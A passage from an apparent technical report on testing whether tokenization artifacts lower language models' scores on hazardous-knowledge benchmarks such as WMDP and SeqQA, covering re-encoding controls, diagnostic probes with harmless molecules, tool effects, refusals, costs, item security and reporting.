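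Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied family DIF on a much larger scale. They used the answers of between 1,823 and 5,000 models to five general benchmarks, and sorted the models by name into five families, such as Llama and Qwen. For each item, they estimated how much better or worse a family did than its models' general skills and the item's difficulty would predict. They then kept the half of the items with the least family DIF, preserving the original mix of subjects and difficulty levels. To avoid circular results, they split the models by owner, chose the items using one half of the owners' models, and ranked the other half's models.

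The overall rankings hardly changed, and at most 4.2 percent of all comparisons between models from different families reversed. Reversals were more common among near ties, the pairs whose original scores were within one percentage point. On four of the five benchmarks, the selected items reversed between 30.9 and 47.1 percent of these pairs, while random selections of equally many items, with the same mix, reversed only 11.4 to 25.2 percent. On the fifth benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, the selected items reversed no more near ties than random ones did (33.8 against 34.7 percent).

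Near ties between models of the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than chance would predict, so differences between families explain only part of the result. No family benefited consistently across the benchmarks. Zheng and Yang did not identify a cause, and differences in tokenizers are only one possibility. Their findings suggest that on hazardous-knowledge benchmarks, a one-point gap between two developers' models is weak evidence of which model knows more, while larger gaps are usually more stable.

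DIF can also arise between two versions of the same item. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared translated versions of a mathematics test and of MMLU, using about 100 models on each. Item response theory describes each item by up to three numbers, which are its difficulty, how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones (its discrimination), and how often a very weak model gets it right by guessing. Difficulty was the most consistent across languages. On the mathematics test, agreement between the languages (1 is an identical ranking of the items, 0 is no agreement) was about 0.52 for difficulty, 0.41 for guessing and 0.18 for discrimination when the researchers estimated all three together.

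To find DIF, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty as a common reference, much as the controls are used here. They then checked whether each remaining item was harder or easier than its English version after adjusting for the language's overall difficulty. On average, 48.3 percent of the tested mathematics items and 31.8 percent of the MMLU items showed significant DIF. For these items, the shift corresponded to roughly 38 percentage points in the probability of a correct answer.

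Translation changes much more than segmentation, and all the models in this study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so these figures can't predict the effect of re-encoding a molecule. They show that the average shift can be modest even when single items shift a lot. If re-encoding helps on half of the at-risk items and hurts equally on the other half, the form effect is zero, but *b* and *c* are both large. The evaluator should report both counts and compare their sum with the number of items that change between two runs of the original form. If far more items change between forms than between those runs, the surface form affects the answers even if the average is unchanged.

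## Deciding whether an error comes from segmentation or missing knowledge

A reliable difference in differences shows that the surface form affects performance on a group of items, but not whether the model fails at reading the string, recalling the fact or working out the answer. The pattern of right and wrong answers across several forms of the same items can narrow down which of these steps fails.

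| Pattern | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong originally, right when respaced | A segmentation artifact | A lucky guess, or a layout that gives away part of the answer or makes the model work more carefully |
| Wrong in every notation, right by common name | The model knows the fact but can't identify the molecule | The cause may be the tokens or too little training on the notations, and the name may contain a hint |
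| Wrong in every form, although the model copies the string correctly | Missing domain knowledge | A mistake in working out the answer, or copying without recognizing what the string represents |
| Right originally, wrong when re-encoded | The re-encoding makes the item harder | A lucky guess the first time, or a memorized string that the model can't actually read |

Guessing produces all four patterns, so the pattern for a single item means little. A model that guesses independently on four forms of a four-option item will be right only on the common-name form about 11 percent of the time and wrong on all four forms about 32 percent of the time. If it guessed this way on 60 items, about six would look like a problem with notation and 19 like missing knowledge.

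### Four harmless cases

The molecules and sequences in these cases are harmless, and the models' answers are invented.

GC content is the share of a DNA sequence's letters that are G or C. In one test item, the model must choose the GC content of ATGCCGTATGCA from 33, 42, 50 and 58 percent. It chooses 42 percent, which corresponds to five of the 12 letters. With spaces between the letters, it chooses 50 percent, which is correct. On 40 similar items, it gets 18 right in the original form and 30 with spaces, while its accuracy on the spaced control items stays the same. Adding spaces doesn't supply the definition of GC content, so the model must already have had that knowledge. It probably missed letters inside longer tokens, but the spaced layout may also have led to more careful counting. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can rule out the effect of layout by changing only the token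 boundaries and not the text.

In another item, the model must name the brain receptors that `Cn1c(=O)c2c(ncn2C)n(C)c1=O` blocks. The molecule is caffeine, and the answer is adenosine receptors. The model answers incorrectly when the question contains the SMILES string, the InChI or the systematic name, but correctly when it contains the word "caffeine". That word contains no hint about adenosine, so the model probably knows the fact. The same swap would be useless for a question about which plant vanillin comes from, because the name hints at the answer. The model evidently can't identify caffeine from its structure. If it can still work out the formula C8H10N4O2 from the SMILES string, a segmentation artifact is less likely, because the model can read the atoms but doesn't recognize their arrangement.

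In the third case, the question is which enzyme cuts DNA at GGATCC. The correct option is BamHI, but the model chooses HindIII whether the sequence is written plainly, with spaces or as a quoted list of letters. When asked to spell the sequence, it writes all six letters correctly. The model can clearly read the sequence, so it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it only in one direction, from the enzyme to the sequence. The evaluator can check by asking what sequence BamHI recognizes. If the model answers GGATCC, it has the fact but can't retrieve it from the sequence.

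In the last item, the model has to count the carbon atoms in `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`. It correctly answers eight, but it answers seven when the same molecule is written as `Oc1ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1`. The molecule is paracetamol, a common painkiller, so the model may have recognized the standard string and recalled the formula without counting. This is plausible, since the best models that Bartmann and colleagues tested all did worse on altered SMILES strings. To check, the evaluator can add one carbon to the standard string, which gives `CCC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`. If the model still answers eight, it is relying on the familiar string, and the original score overstated how well it reads SMILES. If it answers nine, it can count atoms in the usual order, and the unusual order probably caused the error.

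### Five follow-up probes

When a pattern has several possible explanations, the evaluator can make five more requests of the model, in the order below. The evaluator should start a new conversation for each request, so that one answer can't help the model with the next, and run each request several times.

The evaluator first has the model copy the string with one character per line, which tests only the beginning of the reading step. The characters have to be separate because a model can repeat a string token by token without knowing which letters the tokens contain. Failure suggests a reading problem, although the model may lose its place in a long string. Success shows that the model can recover the characters when asked, but it may not have done so while answering the original item.

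Having the model translate the string into another notation tests more of the reading step, because the model needs the atoms and bonds as well as the characters. Software should check that both strings encode the same molecule, since a valid string often encodes the wrong one. In a related task in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, GPT-5.4-Mini wrote molecules from descriptions. With canonical SMILES, 91.6 percent of its strings were valid, but their average similarity to the correct molecules was only 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. A failed translation is weak evidence of a reading problem, since the model may read SMILES well but write the other notation badly. One OLMo model, asked for a molecule in CML, produced a malformed SMILES string instead. Asking for the molecular formula avoids this problem but tests only whether the model can count the atoms.

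The third probe tests recall with a question that uses the substance's common name, such as "Which receptors does caffeine block?", and requires no string reading or calculation. An open question is better than a yes-or-no question, because a model that tends to answer "yes" will appear to have almost all the knowledge being tested. Mo and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested whether Meditron3, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, treated drugs as real. For 474 of 653 drugs, it did not reliably distinguish the real name from a made-up one, yet it still favoured "yes" for the real drug 91 percent of the time. Including a few invented names among the questions would reveal this bias. Mo and colleagues also found that models sometimes attribute the properties of one drug to another whose name has the same ending, so the question should concern something specific to the substance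 rather than to its class.

Next, the evaluator allows step-by-step reasoning, which mainly tests the working-out step. If the model answers correctly only when it can write down intermediate results, it knew the facts but couldn't combine them in a single step. But reasoning also lets the model spell out the string, which helps it read the question, as in the letter-counting experiments. The same may happen with molecules. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 wrote longer reasoning for compact notations than for CML and MolJSON, perhaps because it had to reconstruct the bonds first.

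Reasoning can affect other errors too. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* used a language model to judge molecules that other models wrote for ten descriptions. The judge found hallucinations in 31.2 percent of the answers from an OLMo model without reasoning and 16.2 percent from its reasoning counterpart. The sample is small and the two versions were trained separately, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. In the tests by Mo and colleagues, reasoning made models more cautious about invented drugs but slightly worse at recognizing real ones. Written reasoning can help the evaluator find a mistake, such as a letter dropped while spelling out a sequence, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

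The last probe gives the model a code tool. It tests whether the model can describe a procedure that leads to the answer when a program carries it out.

### Why a gain from tools is ambiguous

A code tool can help with all three steps. To count the G's in a sequence, the model copies the sequence into a short program, which it can do token by token, and Python then works with the actual letters. This avoids errors from how the tokenizer splits the sequence, but the program also does the counting. A program that uses a scientific library may supply facts as well. Biopython, a free library for biology, contains the genetic code and the recognition sites of many enzymes. A model using it could answer the question about GGATCC without having learned which enzyme cuts there.

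SeqQA, the LAB-Bench category on biological sequences, is a natural place to look for this effect. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026; first published September 2025) tests the Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model for writing and analysing code. Meta ran CWM and three other open-weight models on 600 SeqQA questions covering 15 kinds of sequence task, with and without a Python tool. The Python environment included Biopython and three other molecular biology libraries. A model could call the tool up to five times before it saw the question and options again and gave its final answer.

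CWM's accuracy on SeqQA was at or below that of comparable open-weight models, and all four models scored below the human experts, even with Python. Because Meta ran each question only once with Python, the 95 percent interval around a tool-assisted score near 50 percent extends about 4 points in each direction. A gain from Python would not show that segmentation caused the errors, because the libraries also supply facts and do calculations, and showing the question again after the tool calls may help a model.

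*ToolUniverse* (2025), which introduces a platform of scientific tools for AI agents, controlled the comparison on SeqQA more tightly by keeping the agent and its underlying model the same and varying access to the platform's tools. The tools improved accuracy substantially. But the two agents, Claude Code and Codex, can normally write and run code themselves, so the condition without the platform was probably not a text-only test. Codex was also told to use the tools in one condition but received only the benchmark prompt in the other.

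The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for SeqQA2, a harder successor to SeqQA whose scores can't be compared directly with Meta's. GPT-5.5 scored 64.75 percent alone and 75.00 percent with Bioinfoysis, an agent system for analysing biological data. Three other models scored lower alone and reached at least 66 percent with the system. The report credits the gains to turning biological requirements into explicit operations on the sequence and checking the intermediate results, which mostly helps models work out the answer. Some tasks with several dependent steps, such as analysing the amino acids that a reading frame encodes, remained among the hardest even with the system, so access to the exact letters was evidently not enough for them.

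Tools can also supply the missing fact. In *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 answered multiple-choice questions about DNA from the GenomeQA test. One question asked which of four sequences is a target for SRF, a protein that helps switch genes on. Without tools, the model chose wrongly. It then received the output of a program that scans DNA for known binding sites. The output listed the proteins for each option and named SRF next to the fourth, so the model only had to match the name.

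*BeyondBench* (2025) separates the kinds of help somewhat better by giving GPT-5 a calculator, a code tool and web search one at a time. The table includes its results for problems about the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it.

| Test | Model | Tools | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA2 | GPT-5.5 | Agent system for biological data | 64.75 | 75.00 |
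| GenomeQA | Qwen 3 8B | All four DNA analysis programs | 39.28 | 49.39 |
| Fibonacci problems | GPT-5 | Web search | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| Fibonacci problems | GPT-5 | Calculator | 58.4 | 72.6 |
| Fibonacci problems | GPT-5 | Code | 58.4 | 84.2 |

Web search made almost no difference on the Fibonacci problems, so GPT-5 was probably not missing a fact. The calculator helped, and code helped more. These results don't rule out segmentation errors, because Fibonacci numbers soon become long, and the way a tokenizer groups digits can affect addition. A calculator removes both that problem and the ordinary difficulty of the arithmetic.

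An evaluator could separate these causes by testing the model with three versions of the tool. The first would only return the string with each character on its own line, the second would run Python without scientific libraries, and the third would add those libraries. A gain with the first version would suggest that the model had trouble reading the string, because that version does no calculation and supplies no facts. A further gain with plain Python would suggest mostly trouble with calculation, and a gain that appears only with the libraries would suggest missing facts or methods. This design is untested, and it works only if the model calls the tool.

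In one set-up in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), accuracy on questions about molecules rose and fell with how often the model called the tool. Tools also made comparisons between models more sensitive to prompt wording, except when the prompt supplied a finished report, which gave the most stable comparisons. The evaluator should therefore record the number of tool calls. Giving every model the same character-by-character listing, without waiting for a call, would remove this source of variation.

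### What a model can do with tools

For a safety assessment, the gain matters more than the ambiguity about its cause. Someone who wants to analyse a sequence can give the model a Python environment instead of relying on its ability to read the sequence as text, and a segmentation artifact may then no longer have an effect. A text-only score can therefore understate what the model can achieve with tools.

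A model that lacks the knowledge may still be able to look it up. LitQA, another LAB-Bench category, asks for findings from particular scientific papers, which a model is unlikely to have memorized. When Meta gave the models a search tool loaded with all the relevant papers, their scores rose dramatically. LitQA was the only LAB-Bench category in Meta's report where at least one model matched or beat the human experts. A diagnosis of missing knowledge therefore describes only the model by itself, and it is reassuring only to the extent that the knowledge is hard to look up.

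Meta warns that good tools may mask differences between models. If a program solves a sequence problem for two models, they get the same score even if only one has the relevant biological knowledge, and the difference may reappear on a task for which no program exists. Tool-assisted scores can also be too low. Meta provided only a command line and Python in its cybersecurity tests, and it acknowledges that richer tools might have revealed more capability. Evaluators should report text-only and tool-assisted scores separately and describe the tools.

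### Knowledge tied to one notation

A model can have extensive knowledge of molecules that appears only in the notation it learned from. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* found that chemistry tuning raised Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy on SMILES strings from 26 to 92 percent at recognizing tautomers, and from 28 to 95 percent at recognizing molecules that differ by a proton. The tuned model, ChemDFM-R, still could not write valid molecules in several other notations.

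Both recognition tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. Qwen started below that, so it must have been systematically wrong or have often failed to give a usable answer. Part of its gain may come from fixing that problem rather than from new chemical knowledge.

Re-encoding SMILES items for such a model can lower its score even if it has the knowledge and the new tokens are no worse. The reverse can happen when a benchmark uses a notation the model rarely saw in training. The model then fails the original items but succeeds in SMILES, so its errors appear to come from segmentation. To distinguish segmentation from unfamiliarity with the notation, the evaluator can rewrite the molecule within its original notation, for example with explicit bonds. If only changing the notation helps, unfamiliarity is the more likely cause. For the safety conclusion,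 the model should count as having the knowledge in either case, because a user can convert the notation with free software.

### Refusals and unusable answers

Many scoring programs count a refusal as a wrong answer, but a refusal is not reliable evidence about whether the model can read the question, recall the facts or work out the answer. Meta's report lists refusal rates for each benchmark, and most were zero, including those for SeqQA without tools and for VCT. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had the highest rates, refusing 1.72 percent of the WMDP chemistry questions and 3.75 percent of the single-answer questions in a private biology test.

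Refusals have little effect on the total score. A refusal rate of 1.72 percent corresponds to seven of the 408 chemistry questions, and answering all seven correctly would have raised the model's score from 73.3 percent to at most 75.0 percent. The effect could be much larger on a subset. If all seven refusals fell among 60 at-risk items, they would lower accuracy on those items by up to 12 points, which could easily be mistaken for a segmentation artifact or a gap in knowledge.

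A refusal does not prove that the model understood what it refused. Ether0, for example, misidentified an antifungal drug and refused on that basis. Evaluators should therefore not classify refused items as either segmentation artifacts or missing knowledge.

A correct answer in the wrong format can also look like missing knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick and CWM sometimes failed to give their multiple-choice answers in the required format, so Meta had a language model extract the final answer before scoring. If formatting errors are more common in one surface form than in another, they can create a false form effect.

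### Why a gain is stronger evidence than no gain

A re-encoding that adds no information can't give a model a fact it lacks. So if accuracy rises reliably, accuracy on the controls does not rise with it, and the checks find no hints and no change in refusals, the model must have had at least some of the knowledge missing from its original answers. The original failure could still have come from something closely related to segmentation, such as an unfamiliar layout.

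Finding no gain is much less informative. The model may lack the knowledge, but the new form may also be as hard to read as the old one, or its unfamiliarity may cancel the benefit. The model may also read the new form well but fail to work out the answer, or the test may be too small to detect the gain.

For illustration, suppose an evaluator starts with a 30 percent probability that a segmentation artifact affects a set of items. If there is one, re-encoding has a 60 percent chance of removing it, and the test then detects the gain 80 percent of the time. In all other cases, the test shows a false gain 5 percent of the time. Observing a gain raises the probability of an artifact from 30 to 81 percent, but observing no gain lowers it only to 18 percent. If a second, very different re-encoding also showed no gain, the probability would fall further, though by less if both re-encodings share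 the same weakness.

A claim of missing knowledge needs its own positive evidence. The evidence is strongest when a model spells out and translates the strings correctly but can't state the relevant facts, even if asked about the substance by its common name, in several wordings and with time to reason. The model should also answer comparable questions about other substances, to rule out general reluctance or a formatting problem.

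Examining the model's internal states doesn't settle whether an error comes from segmentation or missing knowledge either. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* trained linear predictors to estimate molecular properties from the internal states of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3. For two of the properties, the predictors did much worse than the model did when asked directly. A predictor may therefore fail even when the model can use the relevant information or work it out while writing its answer.

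When re-encoding produces no gain, the upper end of the gain's confidence interval still indicates how far the published score could be off. If the upper end is 19 points on the 60 at-risk items in a set of 408 chemistry questions, the score on the full set could be up to 2.8 points too low. This estimate covers only tokenization artifacts that this re-encoding would have removed.

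## What the controls cost and when to run them

Most of the cost of a re-encoding study comes from people checking the rewritten questions. Model calls are cheap by comparison, at least at current prices, so the main decision is how many questions to have experts review.

### Model calls

Suppose an evaluator runs all 1,273 WMDP biology questions in six forms, the original and five new ones, with five samples of each. That makes 38,190 calls. At 300 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per call, the run uses about 11.5 million input tokens and 76.4 million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the run costs about $1,570. Submitting the calls as a batch, which means giving up immediate replies, halves the cost to about $790.

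The same run would cost about $3,930 at the standard rates in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for its flagship model, and about $39 with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest flagship-series model OpenAI lists. Output tokens make up 97 percent of the bill, so the reasoning setting affects the cost far more than the length of the re-encoded string does. With Opus 5.5, the run would cost $50 if the model gave only an answer letter, at about five tokens per call, and about $7,700 if it used 10,000 tokens of reasoning per call.

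Refusals can waste some of this money. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as agents on biology tasks in *ABC-Bench*, and three refused every attempt at one task. When Zhang and colleagues gave four models a virology test, two refused most or all prompts. A short pilot with the original questions will show whether a model answers often enough for a comparison.

### Expert time

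If an expert spends five minutes on each of the five new forms of a question, checking all 1,273 questions takes about 530 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $53,000, or about $42 per question. Li and colleagues put the cost of developing WMDP at over $200,000 for 4,157 questions, or at least $48 each. Checking the five new forms of a question could therefore cost nearly as much as producing the original.

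The $100 hourly rate is at the upper end of what experts earn for such work. In The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a person involved in one project says at least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering PhD-level science questions. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, gives its average contracted rate as $90. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Biochemists and Biophysicists* reports a median wage of $61.26 an hour for May 2025, excluding an employer's other costs. Academic studies often pay less. Zhang and colleagues paid $50 an hour to participants who could code and $28 to experts who did not code. At $28, the 530 hours would cost about $15,000.

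Five minutes per form may be too little. In *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level retrieval questions, validating a question took 4 minutes on average and annotating one took 10. The questions in *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, went through several rounds of review and revision. The full equivalence check for a plain-language description needs a writer and six other people. If the writer takes 10 minutes and the others 4 minutes each, one description requires 34 minutes of work, and 200 descriptions about 113 hours.

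The table compares the full run with two smaller ones. Its figures are based on the five-minute check, Opus 5.5 at the standard price, and 40 hours of programming at $100 an hour to set up the conversions. The conversion software, such as RDKit and OPSIN, is free.

| Part | All 1,273 questions | 200 at-risk items | 200 at-risk items and 200 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $1,570 | $250 | $490 |
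| Setting up conversions | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Expert checking | $53,000 (530 hours) | $8,300 (83 hours) | $16,700 (167 hours) |
| Total | $58,600 | $12,600 | $21,200 |

The last column is the realistic one, because the comparison doesn't work without controls. But software can check many of the new versions, for example by removing the added spaces or comparing InChIKeys, so experts need to look only at a sample. The evaluator can also reuse checked versions across models, and $16,700 of checking spread over ten models comes to $1,670 per model.

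Reuse also reduces the delay. *MRMR* recommended that annotators do at most ten questions a day. At that pace, five experts would need 20 working days for 1,000 new versions, which could hold up a release. But the versions don't depend on the model under test, so the evaluator can prepare them before the model is ready. Only the segmentation audit has to wait for a new tokenizer.

### Keeping the new versions safe

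Writing 200 items in five new forms creates 1,000 more texts to protect. Some may be more sensitive than the originals, because a common name is easier to look up than an obscure notation. Before Li and colleagues released WMDP, two additional experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was sensitive, and outside lawyers helped assess compliance with US export controls. Having two experts review the 1,000 new versions would take about 133 hours of their time, at 4 minutes per judgement. This review seems unnecessary for mechanical re-encodings of public questions, because anyone can produce them with free software. It is more important for expert-written descriptions and for any version of a private question.

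Items can also leak during preparation. An online paraphrasing service receives every question it rewrites, and looking up a name on a public website discloses the molecule. For private items, the evaluator should run conversion software and any paraphrasing model on its own computers and use a downloaded copy of the chemical database. The logs need the same protection as the questions, because anyone with the tokenizer can turn token IDs back into text.

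Published variants can also end up in training data. A developer who removes benchmark questions from its training text by searching for exact matches would miss a version with spaces between the letters. Future models might then do well on the re-encoded form because they have memorized it, and the comparison would no longer measure how well they read it. *MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid et al., 2025), a framework for rating benchmarks, recommends canary strings, unique markers that help detect whether a model has trained on a text. Each file of variants should contain one, although it helps only if developers look for it.

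Recent biosecurity benchmarks keep most of their sensitive content private. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) restricts access to its full set of 107 evaluations and publishes two paired examples. *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models disclose dangerous biomedical details, plans to release its scoring code, item identifiers, aggregate results, and templates with placeholders for restricted names and details. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes tiers for model answers, under which no general user would get the most dangerous content, verified researchers could get other dual-use content, and everyone could get the rest. An evaluator could sort re-encoded items into similar tiers.

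A parallel set of harmless strings of the same type and similar length works better than placeholders, which remove the string whose segmentation is in question. Another evaluator can use the set to check the conversion program and the calculations, but not the result on the restricted items.

### A procedure in three stages

The cheapest steps should come first, and the evaluator should continue only while the result could still change a decision.

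1. Audit the segmentation. Software flags the questions with technical strings, and two people judge which ones the model has to read. If it flags 400 questions and each person spends a minute on each, this takes 13 hours.
2. Run automatic re-encodings on the at-risk items and controls. With 200 of each, the original form, two different new forms and five samples, this takes 6,000 calls and costs about $250. Software checks every conversion, and an expert checks a tenth of the new versions, which takes about seven hours.
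3. Pay for expert-written descriptions of the at-risk items, with matching changes to the controls. The 200 descriptions alone cost about $11,300 at $100 an hour.

Apart from setting up the conversions, the first two stages cost about $2,200.

The rule for continuing needs four numbers. *S* is the model's published score, *T* is the threshold that matters for the decision, *r* is the share of at-risk items in the benchmark, and *U* is the largest plausible artifact on those items, in percentage points. The evaluator should go on to the next stage only if *S* is below *T* and

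*S* + *rU* ≥ *T*.

After the audit, *U* is 100 minus the model's percentage accuracy on the at-risk items, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. After the second stage, *U* is the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the difference in differences, using the larger value if the two forms disagree. If *S* is above *T*, no control is needed, since correcting for an artifact would only raise the score.

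The rule also assumes that crossing the threshold would change what the developer does. If the developer would add the same safeguards either way, there is no reason to run the test.

### One score and three thresholds

Meta reports that its coding model CWM answered 78.1 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Qwen3-Coder scored 83.2 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 86.4 percent, the highest in the comparison. Meta justifies releasing CWM by arguing that it performs at or below the level of comparable open-weight models.

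Suppose that 200 of the 1,273 questions are at risk and that CWM answered half of them correctly. Suppose also that the second stage gives the 12-point difference in differences from the earlier worked example, with an interval from 4 to 20 points. The 80 percent threshold in the table is invented.

| Threshold | Distance from CWM's score (points) | Highest possible score after the audit (%) | Upper estimate after automatic re-encoding (%) | Decision |
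|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, 86.4% | 8.3 | 86.0 | Not needed | Stop after the audit |
| Qwen3-Coder, 83.2% | 5.1 | 86.0 | 81.2 | Stop after the second stage |
| Invented limit, 80% | 1.9 | 86.0 | 81.2 | Consider expert-written versions |

The evaluator doesn't need to run any controls to determine whether CWM could outscore every comparison model. Even if CWM answered all 200 at-risk questions correctly, it would still score just below Llama 4 Maverick. Correcting Llama's score for its own artifacts could only widen the gap.

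The second stage doesn't settle whether the model is above the 80 percent limit, because it puts the corrected score at about 80.0 percent, with a range from 78.7 to 81.2. Expert-written descriptions could settle this if they help more than the automatic forms did. For example, a difference of 25 points, with an interval from 17 to 33, would put the corrected score between 80.8 and 83.3 percent. But the descriptions might also leave the question open, because the sample is still only 200 items. A developer that can accept treating the model as above the limit should probably do so instead of paying for the descriptions.

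Stopping at the second stage is somewhat risky because the upper estimate of 81.2 percent accounts only for artifacts that the two automatic forms would have removed, so the two forms should be as different as possible. The published scores also have a sampling error of about 2 points in each direction for these models, so no decision should rest only on a gap of a few tenths of a point.

### Whether to run the controls routinely

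The simplest argument against running the controls routinely is that tokenization may affect few items. No published count exists for WMDP, but if 5 percent of a benchmark's questions were at risk and a model already answered half of them correctly, even a complete correction would raise its score by only 2.5 percentage points. A share that small is a good reason to skip the later stages, but the evaluator needs the audit to find out what the share is. The audit takes little effort, and everyone who runs the benchmark can use its result.

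A single automatic re-encoding seems worth running for each new model family, even though stronger models may need it less. Some of the evidence on unusual tokenizations and long reasoning suggests that stronger models may be less sensitive to segmentation, and they tend to score high enough that there is little left to correct. But that evidence comes almost entirely from harmless tasks, and developers also release small models and low-effort settings, where people are most likely to take a low score as reassurance.

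The objection that tool-based tests make these controls unnecessary is harder to answer. In *ABC-Bench*, the agents could handle DNA sequences with Python instead of reading them as text, and all the tested models outperformed the median human expert on every task. If a developer already has such results, a tokenization artifact in a multiple-choice test may not affect its decision. But *ABC-Bench* has only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues needed 175 hours of expert work for its human baselines. Text-only tests cover many more topics and remain part of safety reports, including Meta's. If a low score on one of them is treated as evidence of safety, someone should check whether the model could read the questions.

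For this problem, testing a few well-checked forms of the at-risk items is a better use of money than testing many forms of every item. Raldua Veuthey and colleagues do give a reason to test more forms than the procedure above does. They found that most cybersecurity benchmarks did poorly on prompt robustness, and their framework gives its top rating only to benchmarks with at least 50 varied prompts per task. For the WMDP biology questions, 50 forms with five samples each would cost about $13,100 in model calls. Checking the 49 new forms of each question, at five minutes per form, would take about 5,200 expert hours, or $520,000.

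The audit should therefore be routine, automatic re-encoding should depend on the rule above, and expert-written versions should be rare.

### What to report

Another evaluator can repeat the comparison only if the report gives enough detail about the items, the forms and the model's settings. It should include:

- the benchmark version, the number of at-risk and control items, their identifiers, and the rule for choosing them
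- the model version, provider, test dates, system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning level and output limit for every form
- the tokenizer and its version, or the open tokenizers that stood in for it, with summary measures of the segmentation
- the conversion code and software versions, the exact separators and added instructions, and a harmless example of each form
- the number of rejected versions and the reasons
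- the number of people who wrote and checked the versions, their qualifications, and how the evaluator recruited them, which is what *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state about human graders
- the main comparison and the threshold, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them
- for each form, the accuracy, the number of items that changed in each direction, and separate counts of refusals and unreadable answers
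- the difference in differences with its interval, the values of *r* and *U*, and the stage at which testing stopped
- the token counts, expert hours and prices, with the date of the prices
- which materials are restricted, and how a qualified evaluator can request them

Prices change quickly, so a cost estimate should give the date of the prices it uses. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, calculates its cost per attempt from token counts and the prices on August 13, 2026, and states that this excludes web search and hosted tools. Meta's report is a useful model for reporting settings, since it lists the system prompt, sampling settings, output limit and reasoning level for each model. Meta also tried several system prompts and reported the best result for each area. A re-encoding study should not do this, because a prompt chosen for the original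 form could put the re-encoded forms at a disadvantage.
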